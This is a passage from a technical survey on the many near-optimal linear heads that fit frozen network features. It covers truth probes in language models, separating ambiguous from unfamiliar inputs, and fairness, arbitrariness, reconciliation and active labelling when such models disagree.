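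An erasure experiment in the same paper meets that condition more clearly. It used *LEACE* (2023), a formula that removes all linear information about a label while changing the vectors as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased the truth of fictional statements and then trained a probe on definitions. The probe still classified definitions perfectly but performed at chance on fiction. Because the erasure is linear, the erasure and the probe together form a single linear head on the original activations. That head and an ordinary definitions probe fit the definitions equally well, but only the ordinary probe also works on fiction. The erasure guarantees the failure on fiction, so the informative result is that the fit to definitions did not get worse.

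Earlier work used null-space projection mainly to remove unwanted information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Null It Out* and applied it to frozen vectors for the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. The researchers used 300 classifiers on biographies represented by BERT, an early language model. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions encode gender.

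That count depends heavily on which direction is removed first. For example, two coordinates might both record whether a statement is true, each with its own small error. The probes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular and both predict the label. If the first probe is $(1,0)$, removing it leaves the second coordinate intact, and the count is two. If the first probe is $(1,1)$, removing it leaves only the difference between the coordinates, which consists entirely of errors, so the count is one.

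Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found this effect in the same gender experiments. Null-space projection generally needed 10 to 15 rounds to remove the linear information, while a single projection along the difference between the class averages removed it. Null-space projection typically uses a support vector machine, which sets its direction by the outermost points of each class, so it can miss much of the difference between the averages and leave it for later rounds. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts fit the labels, and even of how many copies of one concept the model stores.

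*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction carries the truth of facts the model knows, and that further dimensions "add no separation". This rules out a second direction that improves the separation of true from false, but other heads could still separate them about as well. Redundant copies of the truth signal could each predict truth alone, yet add little to a probe that already uses the best direction.

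Steering vectors can also be highly redundant. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 86% and 94% of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output, so two very different vectors can do the same thing.

### Searching for truth without labels

If labelled statements leave several concepts open, one might hope that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. As *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains, it uses pairs of opposite statements without saying which one is true, and people use true labels only to evaluate the result. For a pair $x^+$ and $x^-$, a probe that assigns probabilities $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$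 has the loss

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the evasive answer of one half for both.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy this objective perfectly. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of the question behind a pair, such as whether it mentions an animal. It would give $x^+$ probability 1 and $x^-$ probability 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. Either way, the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero, which is the best that even a perfect truth probe could achieve.

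The proof concerns probes in general, but in high dimensions a linear head can usually produce such answers too, for the same reason that heads can produce every labelling of a few examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 pairs whose activation vectors are linearly independent, for each of the $2^{200}$ ways of sorting the questions into two groups, some head brings the loss close to zero. The near-optimal set is therefore far larger than it would be with labels, which would at least exclude the animal-reader.

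Most of these heads would be meaningless on new pairs, and a probe is more likely to follow whatever varies most within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that even a property of the question, which is the same for both statements in a pair, can mislead the probe, because the model's activations may combine it with the difference between the two statements. For example, Farquhar and colleagues used random words as distractors. If the activations encode whether a distracting word is present and which version of the statement the model is processing, they may also encode the combination of the two, which reverses within each pair just as truth does.

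Farquhar and colleagues also compared the search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and does not use the consistency rule about negations. The two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The researchers take this as a sign that the rule has little influence on the result. But the methods could also agree more often than expected if both found truth and tended to get the same difficult questions wrong, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the proof.

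## Telling an ambiguous concept from an unfamiliar input

When near-optimal heads disagree about an input, the next step depends on why they disagree. If the labels fit two concepts, someone has to decide which one they meant. If the input is unlike anything in the training data, someone has to decide whether the classifier should handle such inputs at all. The heads' scores can't distinguish these cases with labelled data alone.

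### The rotation argument

In the three-feature example, the mismatched photograph $(1,-1,0)$ and the robot drawing $(0,0,1)$ both lie outside the span of the labelled vectors, and their scores vary widely across near-optimal heads.

Let $Q$ be a rotation that leaves every labelled feature vector $x_i$ where it is. Rotations preserve lengths and dot products, so for any head $w$,

$$Qw \cdot x_i = Qw \cdot Qx_i = w \cdot x_i.$$

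The head $Qw$ therefore has the same loss as $w$. It also has the same length, and hence the same penalty, so it is in the Rashomon set exactly when $w$ is. Since $Qw \cdot Qx = w \cdot x$, the near-optimal heads give the rotated input $Qx$ the same collection of scores as they give $x$.

For the toy photographs, a quarter turn around the line through $(1,1,0)$ leaves all the labelled photographs in place and moves $(1,-1,0)$ to $(0,0,1.414)$, a robot drawing with a slightly stronger robot feature. The range of scores, their variance and the share of heads on each side of zero are the same for both inputs. Both inputs are also the same distance from each labelled photograph, so a nearest-neighbour search can't distinguish them either. Any method that distinguishes them must use information that the rotation changes.

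### Information that the rotation changes

One option is to treat some feature directions as special. Suppose we cap the sum of the absolute weights at 1.2 instead of capping the length of the weight vector. Heads that fit the toy labels exactly can then give the mismatched photograph any score from $-1.2$ to 1.2, but can give the robot drawing only scores from $-0.2$ to 0.2. Weight on the robot coordinate counts toward the cap without helping to fit the labels. This works because the toy coordinates happen to be expression, lettering and robot. A real network's coordinates need not line up with concepts, so we would first have to find directions that do.

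The useful directions may also depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect unfamiliar images by how far their features lay from the training features in four image networks. Keeping only the most informative directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. For one network, the 32 directions that worked best for new kinds of object made it harder to detect pictures of textures or of plants and animals.

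Unlabelled target data can help by showing which combinations occur. If the collection contains smiling faces with SAD on them and no robots, only the first disagreement matters in practice. But if it contains robots facing left and right, at $(0,0,\pm 1.414)$, the rotation argument applies to the whole collection, because the same quarter turn maps the two kinds of mismatched photograph to the two kinds of robot.

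When Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a reader objected that the task was really clustering unlabelled data. One could sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters and use the labelled photographs to identify A (smiling, HAPPY) and B (unsmiling, SAD), leaving C and D. One classifier then counts A and C as positive, and the other counts A and D.

Much of this is true. The ACE method of Daniels and colleagues also needs unlabelled mismatches and, like clustering, favours boundaries in regions with few inputs. But besides identifying two clusters, the labels exclude every classifier that fails to separate A from B. Without labels, an algorithm might group photographs of faces by age, hairstyle or background instead. Clustering is also difficult when mismatches are rare. At a mix rate of 10%, 1,000 photographs might include 450 of each matching kind and only 50 of each mismatched kind, so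 an algorithm told to find four clusters may well split the large groups and absorb the small ones. The reader acknowledged that a competitive method would have to use the labels during clustering, and such a method would be closely related to ACE.

Clustering doesn't solve the problem of novelty, though. If robots form a fifth cluster, there are eight ways to divide C, D and the robots between the two classes, and the clusters don't show which divisions match concepts a person would recognise.

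The third option is to measure density separately, by fitting a probability distribution to the features of a reference collection and treating inputs in sparse regions as unfamiliar. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. A Gaussian distribution fitted to the clean toy photographs has no spread in either the mismatched or the robot direction, so it excludes the mismatched photograph and the robot drawing equally. In real photographs, smiles vary in breadth and lettering varies in boldness. Suppose that within each class, expression and lettering each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the robot coordinate has one of 0.05. The mismatched photograph is then 8 standard deviations from the nearest class centre, and the robot drawing is about 21. A cut-off between 8 and 21 would separate them, but the labelled photographs give no reason to put it there, since both inputs are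 far outside the normal range.

A wider reference collection, such as varied photographs of people with words on them, would make the mismatched photograph familiar but leave the robot unfamiliar. A collection as wide as a large network's pretraining data would probably include robots too, so whoever chooses the reference partly decides which inputs count as novel. Density, like volume, also depends on the coordinates. Li and colleagues point out that stretching the feature space changes an input's density but not the ratio between its densities under two distributions. Using that ratio would require a model of how novel inputs are distributed, which is usually unavailable.

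### Variance from a Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer replaces the single best head with a probability distribution over heads and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Its variance is closely related to the ellipsoid of near-optimal heads. Assume a Gaussian prior on the weights with variance $1/(n\lambda)$ in every direction. The negative logarithm of the posterior distribution is then $nL(w)$ plus a constant, where $L$ is the penalised loss. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the best head $\hat w$, with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. The score at $x$ has variance

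$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{x^\top H^{-1} x}{n},$$

so the ellipsoid's range of scores can be written as

$$\hat w \cdot x \;\pm\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon n}\;\sigma(x).$$

With 20 labels and a tolerance of 0.1, the range extends two standard deviations on either side of its centre. The Bayesian version gives less weight to extreme heads but ranks inputs by width in the same order.

The rotation argument applies here too. For an input entirely outside the span of the labelled vectors, the variance is its squared length times the prior variance, whatever the labels are. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approximation, in which the inverse covariance is $\Lambda_0 + X^\top X$, where $\Lambda_0$ is the inverse prior covariance, so the labels don't affect it. With a prior variance of 1, twenty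 labelled toy photographs reduce the variance for a matching photograph from 2 to about 0.05. The variance stays at 2 for a mismatched photograph and for a robot drawing of the same length.

Marković and colleagues tested this kind of head on frozen features from DINOv3, a large image network. They added a little variance at each training step, because the variance would otherwise shrink towards zero as data accumulated. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each head accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

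| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary head (%) | Earlier Bayesian head (%) | New Bayesian head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 27.6 | 25.6 | 17.9 |

The detection score was the highest class probability, which depends on the average head as well as the variance. The researchers call the result indirect evidence that the variance is informative. The test didn't include familiar features in new combinations, so a head that treated mismatched photographs exactly like house numbers could have scored just as well.

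More labelled data can make this method worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to frozen features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the distribution over heads narrowed and the layer got worse at detecting other objects, until it was almost the same as a single ordinary head. In the toy example the variance for robots would never shrink, but real features probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so enough images will constrain the weights in those directions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar loss of disagreement as networks grow.

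Bayesian methods are better at separating disagreement among heads from doubt within each head. For an input $x$, let $p_w(x)$ be the class probabilities from head $w$, $\bar p(x)$ their average over heads, and $\mathbb{H}$ the entropy. Then

$$\mathbb{H}[\bar p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{H}[p_w(x)] + I(x).$$

The mutual information $I(x)$, often called epistemic uncertainty, is zero when all heads give the same probabilities. The average of the heads' entropies is called aleatoric uncertainty. If every head gives a half-smile a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If half the heads give a mismatched photograph a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the total is again 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it are mutual information. These two values easily distinguish the half-smile from the mismatched photograph, but a robot drawing could have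 the same values as the mismatched photograph.

### Disagreement and familiarity together

Measuring disagreement and familiarity separately gives four possibilities. In this table, an input is familiar if its features are close to those of varied photographs of people, some with words on them.

| Features | Heads | Example | A case the scheme gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Agree | A smiling face with HAPPY on it | A grimace with HAPPY on it, if the network encodes grimaces as smiles |
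| Familiar | Disagree | A smiling face with SAD on it | A half-smile with no word, where the expression itself is borderline |
| Unfamiliar | Agree | A smiling face with HAPPY on it, under green light | A snarling dog with HAPPY on it, if the heads treat bared teeth as a smile |
| Unfamiliar | Disagree | A drawing of a robot | A smiling cartoon face with SAD on it, which is new and also fits the two concepts differently |

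One would look for concept ambiguity in the second row. Using mutual information would remove many of the half-smiles from that row. The cartoon face is harder to handle, because flagging it as novel could lead someone to discard it, even though it would have revealed the rival concept.

The grimace is the most worrying case because neither measure flags it. Li and colleagues produced a real example by training a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Nothing in its training required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. Distance from the training features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A Bayesian last layer cannot fix this, because every head receives nearly the same features for both animals. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) makes the related criticism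 that such layers capture uncertainty only in the final linear step.

A familiar background can also make a new object look familiar. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a classifier for dogs, wolves and foxes, which usually appear on grass. A cat on a laptop is new in both object and background, but a cat on grass may look familiar. Heads that all rely on the grass would also agree about the cat. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), who study how to choose which predictions to send to a human reviewer in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models in a Rashomon set can agree and all be wrong.

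### Tests with ambiguous and novel inputs

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested two measures, the entropy of a network's class probabilities and feature density, on ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits mixed with generated ones that resemble more than one number, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. To compute feature density, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the training features and added up the densities.

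Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it ranged from low to high for clothing. Density separated clothing from digits, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. Separating clothing by density required training the network under a constraint that keeps it from giving different inputs the same features. In two networks trained without the constraint, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

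The researchers also used the measures to choose which digits to label from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Accuracy was 70% after 240 labels when they chose digits with low density, but it never exceeded about 50% when they chose digits with high entropy, presumably because most of those digits were ambiguous.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous digits in Mukhoti and colleagues' dataset had unambiguous labels. It introduced new sets of ambiguous digit and clothing images, and tested 16 measures on four network architectures. For novel inputs, it used clothing images with the digit networks and digit images with the clothing networks. The table shows the AUROC of four of the measures for separating each kind of input, ambiguous or novel, from ordinary inputs.

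| Measure | Ambiguous digits | Clothing as novel input | Ambiguous clothing | Digits as novel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Distance from training features | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Entropy and feature distance complement each other well here. Mutual information is the closest of the four measures to disagreement within a Rashomon set. In theory it should be low for inputs that are merely ambiguous, but on the digit networks it was similar for ambiguous and novel inputs.

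These results don't carry over to concept ambiguity, for two reasons. First, an ambiguous digit is an unclear image, like a half-smile, whereas a mismatched photograph shows a clear expression and a clear word. Second, both experiments made ambiguous examples familiar by putting them in the training set, but mismatched photographs are by definition missing from the labelled data. When the networks in the second experiment trained only on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits became partly novel. Their average entropy fell from 1.22 to 0.73, and entropy was less useful for finding them.

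*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses a few labelled examples to compute a distribution over linear heads on frozen features. It reports how much information the probe has about an input, here called the knowledge score, separately from how ambiguous the label is. People disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, and the probe gave this a probability of 57% with a high knowledge score of 2.3. In another example, a made-up word, "blicket", was introduced with a picture of an olive in a martini glass. The probe gave an olive on a tree a 91% probability of being a blicket, but the knowledge score was only 0.49.

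In the "blicket" case the concept is ambiguous, because the word might mean olives or things served in cocktails. Wang and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a lack of observations, and they use the same variance across heads to detect novel inputs. Their method therefore separates a fuzzy label from concept ambiguity and novelty, but does not distinguish between those two, as expected from the rotation argument. In their novelty tests it did about as well as the best existing methods, but the novel inputs were images of random noise, which are much easier to recognise as novel than a new kind of object.

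Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs are harder to tell apart in natural images. Li and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Measures of a classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Feature density isn't dependable either. On a difficult set of unfamiliar objects, Mukhoti and colleagues' density measure reached 0.59 with a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.51 for entropy.

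Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) ran the closest test of mismatched photographs in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. They trained networks on celebrity photographs in which the label always matched a second attribute, such as wearing a hat. In the test photographs, the two matched only half the time. The networks got 90–98% of the mismatched photographs wrong, so they had mostly learned the second attribute.

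To try to detect the mismatches, the researchers find directions in which the network's weights can change with little effect on the training loss, and measure how strongly such changes would affect the network's output for an input. For a linear head, if they keep only the directions with no effect on the training loss, the result is the length of $x_\perp$, the part of the input outside the span. One version measures the effect on the prediction. Another measures the effect on the loss for each possible label and takes the smallest. The table gives the AUROC for detecting mismatches.

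| Label and second attribute | Effect on prediction | Effect on loss | Low class probability | Distance to nearest final-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Male, hat | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Feature distance was close to chance in three of the four cases. This is expected under the scheme if mismatched photographs look familiar, but it would also happen if the network had discarded the intended attribute. The results for disagreement were disappointing. The prediction version, the direct counterpart of the range of scores, never got above 0.58. The loss version did better for one label, but its results closely followed those of the network's ordinary confidence. These were whole networks trained on the correlated photographs, so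 a frozen network with richer features might give a clearer result.

Madras and colleagues did not include novel objects in this test, and the digit experiments did not include new combinations of clear features. A direct comparison would put mismatched photographs and robot drawings through the same frozen network and measure both disagreement and density. Success on one task is a poor substitute for that comparison. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested 14 methods on data with repeated human labels and found that their ranking changed across tasks, one of which was detecting unfamiliar inputs.

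For language models, the mismatched inputs for such a comparison are easy to build, since "smaller than" sentences already separate truth from relative size, but novel inputs are harder. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) switched to images for its test of novelty because developers often don't disclose what their language models were trained on, and the training data are so vast that it is unclear which texts would be unfamiliar.

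## What a large set implies for choosing, labelling and acting

Researchers have drawn very different lessons from large Rashomon sets. Some see a chance to pick a simpler or fairer model with little loss of accuracy, while others see arbitrary decisions about individuals. Proposed responses include merging the conflicting models, collecting more labels, and having the system abstain. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data about people, where outcomes are noisy, and only some of it carries over to heads on frozen features.

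### Choosing a simpler or fairer model

Semenova and colleagues argue that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when the Rashomon ratio is large, meaning that a large share of the models in a class are near-optimal. Their argument involves a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. In the easiest case, the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share $\rho$ of the complex models is near-optimal, the probability that none of $N$ simple models is near-optimal is about

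$$(1-\rho)^N.$$

With a ratio of 1% and 526 simple models, this is 0.5%. (One of the paper's tables lists a ratio of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$% as enough for 100,000 simple models, but the paper's own formula gives about 0.005%.)

If a near-optimal simple model exists, the lowest training loss among the simple models should be close to the lowest true loss among the complex ones. The theorem's margin of error depends on the number of labels. With 20 labels, 1,000 simple models and a loss between 0 and 1, the training loss could, at 95% confidence, be as much as 0.51 below that true loss, or above it by 0.27 plus the tolerance used to define "near-optimal". This margin is too wide to be useful for a head fitted to a few examples.

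Semenova and colleagues concede that nobody would choose a simple class by random sampling. A more realistic version of the argument assumes that the loss is smooth and that every complex model is within some distance $\delta$ of a simple one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues explain this version in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) by packing balls of radius $\delta$ into the Rashomon set. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple, near-optimal models as it has room for non-overlapping balls.

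On the FICO credit data, seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, had test accuracies between 70% and 74%, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. Rudin says the same pattern holds for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. When several models are about equally accurate, a user can choose one that is easy to check, treats groups more equally or never lowers a risk score when a risk factor gets worse.

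This argument is weaker for heads on frozen features. Rudin and colleagues attribute large Rashomon sets partly to noise, which makes complex models overfit and so leads people to choose simpler model classes. The HAPPY/SAD photographs have no noise, and their Rashomon set is large because some combinations are missing.

The assumption about distance also fails for the most obvious kind of simple head, one with few non-zero weights. For a head of length 1 with equal weights on 1,000 coordinates, the nearest head with only ten non-zero weights is 0.995 away, only slightly closer than the all-zero head, which is 1 away. The balls are a problem too, because if the labels tightly constrain a few directions, an ellipsoid of near-optimal heads can have a huge volume and still be too thin to contain a ball.

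A head with few weights isn't necessarily easy to understand either. In the toy representation, the face-reader and the word-reader each use one coordinate, so preferring heads with few weights would pick out the two concepts. If the network instead encoded the sum and the difference of expression and lettering, the simplest head would use only the sum, which mixes the two concepts. Users of Proto-RSet could choose sensibly among prototypes because they could look at them, which is rarely possible with the coordinates of a frozen representation.

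Choosing a fair model requires a deliberate search. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a randomly chosen near-optimal model is much less fair than the fairest one. They study the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every sufficiently accurate labelling of a dataset. The set grows very quickly as the allowed loss of accuracy increases. In large datasets, its average member loses about as much accuracy as allowed, because there are far more ways to make many mistakes than few. A company that accepts a 2% loss of accuracy to look for a fairer model should therefore expect to lose about 2%.

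Heads that classify every labelled example correctly predict the same classes on those examples, so they are equal there on any fairness measure based on predicted classes. Searching for a fairer head would require target data that records each person's group.

### Decisions that depend on the choice of model

Having many good models to choose from can be a problem for someone whose release from prison depends on a risk score, because the models may disagree about that person. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 alternative linear scoring systems within a tolerance of one percentage point and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two randomly chosen systems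 agreed about a person 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Agreement could have been much lower. If $K$ models are wrong about each person $\mu$ times on average, where $\mu$ is a whole number, Singh and Castillo prove that average pairwise agreement is at least

$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu)}{\binom{K}{2}}.$$

For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, this is 54%. The real models mostly made the same mistakes, although their weights differed considerably.

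Even so, the prediction for about 30% of people depended on which system the prison service might have picked. The figure for the whole Rashomon set may be higher, because the search looked for systems with similar error rates across groups, not for conflicting predictions. Marx and colleagues found over four times as much ambiguity in the COMPAS data with a full search as with a collection of ordinary models.

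In medical imaging, the measured rate of disagreement between models varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several pretrained networks, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell images with one network and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. But the researchers counted models as equally good if a statistical test found no significant difference in their accuracy, and the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. For the network with 50% disagreement, the best copy misclassified 7.1% of those images, and copies with error rates of up to almost 17.9% still counted as equally good, so some of the disagreement probably comes from models that really were worse.

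Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, object that near-optimal models agree too much. They simulated a hospital programme with 250 places for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year. They collected near-optimal models in four ways and, for each model, selected the 250 patients with the highest predicted chance of qualifying. Any two selections agreed on 95–99% of patients. Depending on the method, 15–30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model.

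They compared this with every possible selection that contains the same number of qualified patients. Two such selections, drawn at random, treat a patient the same way only 80% of the time, so the researchers conclude that the Rashomon set badly underrepresents the equally good options. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 80% comes from giving every qualified patient a 68% chance of a place and every unqualified patient a 5% chance, which requires already knowing who will fall ill.

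A more serious finding is that no model selected some of the patients. This may be partly because the models were poorly sampled. Adversarial perturbation of the weights produced 999 models but only 54 different selections, while training on resampled data produced 997 models and 997 different selections. It may also be partly because the records did not distinguish these patients from healthier ones, in which case even a complete search would have missed them. Similarly, a linear head cannot use a feature that its frozen network has discarded.

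Researchers disagree about whether "arbitrary" is the right word for such decisions. Jain and colleagues do not call a model arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's purpose. They object more to one model rejecting the same people everywhere. Ganesh and colleagues apply the word to choices such as a random seed, and call a choice "conventional" if a developer follows common practice without knowing its effects. The choice of a pretrained network is often conventional, and it can determine which concept a head follows.

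In the HAPPY/SAD case, the labeller knows a good reason to prefer one reader over the other. Choosing a model at random, which some philosophers recommend so that the same people are not always rejected, would ignore that reason.

### Reconciling models that disagree

If two models disagree about a group of people, the labels of that group can show that at least one of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein used this idea in a procedure called Reconcile, which Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested on five datasets. It works roughly as follows:

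1. Find the inputs to which the first model gives a probability at least $\gamma$ higher than the second does, and those to which it gives one at least $\gamma$ lower.
2. Choose one of these groups, and compare its average label with each model's average prediction.
3. Shift the predictions of a model that is clearly off so that its average matches the labels.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\gamma$ on less than a share $\alpha$ of inputs.

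For example, if the models' average predictions for a group are 0.7 and 0.3 and 35% of its labels are positive, the first model's predictions for the group all drop by 0.35. Each correction lowers that model's Brier score, its average squared error, by at least $\alpha\gamma^2/16$. The score can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is at most

$$\frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\gamma^2},$$

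where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the initial Brier scores. Behzad and colleagues found that the procedure converged quickly and left the two models almost identical.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) extends the idea to 25 models at once. The method starts with the pairs that disagree most and moves the worse model's predictions towards both the validation labels and the average prediction of all the models. On four datasets, this cut pairwise disagreement rates by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the models.

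These results apply to models that predict the same thing and have labels where they disagree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), which studies when separately trained models will agree without such repairs, also assumes that all the data come from one distribution. The face-reader and the word-reader predict different things but agree on every labelled photograph, so Reconcile would stop at once and leave their conflict on the target photographs unchanged.

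Labels for mismatched photographs would help if all the labellers had the same concept in mind. But if half wanted an emotion detector and half wanted a text reader, half the labels for each kind of mismatch would be positive, and Reconcile would move both models to about 0.5. That is an accurate estimate of how likely a random labeller is to give a positive label, but neither group would get the classifier it wanted.

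The version by Haghighat and colleagues could do real damage here, because it applies each correction to every test input on which the same two models disagree in the same direction. For example, the face-reader might give a probability of 0.4, and the word-reader 0.9, to some validation photographs of half-smiles with HAPPY on them. If 90% of these photographs are labelled positive, a correction based only on the labels raises the face-reader's predictions by 0.5. The same correction applies to unsmiling faces with HAPPY on them, where it might raise the face-reader's probability from 0.05 to 0.55 and so change its answer to match the word-reader's. Copying corrections in this way is reasonable for test data from the same source as the validation data.

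Their outlier correction is riskier still. It flips a training label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it, assuming the label is probably a mistake. In the original Waterbirds data, models that rely on the background would predict the wrong label for many of the few images where the bird and background don't match. Flipping those labels would remove the only labelled evidence that the task is to classify the bird rather than the background.

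### Choosing which examples to label

More labels help only where the candidates disagree. With two candidates and a mix rate of 10%, ten random target labels include one useful label on average, with a 35% chance of none. A single label on a photograph where the two candidates disagree is enough to choose between them, provided that the label is correct and one of the candidates is right. DivDis chooses which examples to label in this way.

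Neither condition is safe to assume. If one label in ten is wrong and the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, one label makes the candidate it fits 90% likely, and a second label that agrees raises this to 98.8%. The labeller may also have wanted something else, such as smiling faces marked HAPPY. A smiling face marked SAD would then get a negative label, which fits the classifier that reads the word. Only a negative label on an unsmiling face marked HAPPY would show that this classifier is wrong too. At least one photograph of each kind of mismatch is therefore worth labelling.

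With more candidates, labelling a well-chosen input can rule out half of them, so three labels can be enough to narrow eight candidates to one. In the worst case, each input separates only one candidate from all the others, and narrowing eight to one can take seven labels.

A Rashomon set of linear heads has infinitely many candidates, but the ellipsoid approximation shows what a label would achieve. Adding an example $x$ with curvature $c$ changes the Hessian from $H$ to $H + c\,xx^\top$. For another input $x'$, the quantity $x'^\top H^{-1}x'$, which sets the width of its range of scores, then falls by

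$$\frac{c\,(x'^\top H^{-1}x)^2}{1 + c\,x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

A sensible query is the input whose label would most reduce the total uncertainty over all the target inputs. Choosing the input with the widest range of predictions could waste a label on a single strange drawing. Using the total favours inputs that share their uncertainty with many others. If the target data contains 100 mismatched photographs and two robots, this rule favours labelling a mismatched photograph.

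In the toy example with $\lambda = \varepsilon = 0.01$, suppose there are 20 labelled photographs, all matching. Near-optimal heads give a smiling face with the word SAD on it scores from −2 to 2, and more matching photographs would not narrow this range. Labelling just one such mismatched photograph positive changes the range to about 0.4 to 3.0, so every near-optimal head now classifies these photographs as positive. The range for the robot drawing stays the same.

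However, if there were already 1,000 matching photographs, the same label would only change the range to about −1.9 to 2.1. The loss is an average, so the one informative label would count for about a thousandth of it. Anyone who pays for a label that separates two concepts should therefore give it extra weight, or discard every head that contradicts it.

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler method on real data. They fine-tuned a network on a few labelled examples, requested labels for the examples it was least confident about, and repeated the process. The table compares this method with choosing examples at random.

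| Dataset and task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kind of bird | 11 | 5 times |
| Wildlife cameras, species | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson, whether a person is present | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 1 | 1.3 times |

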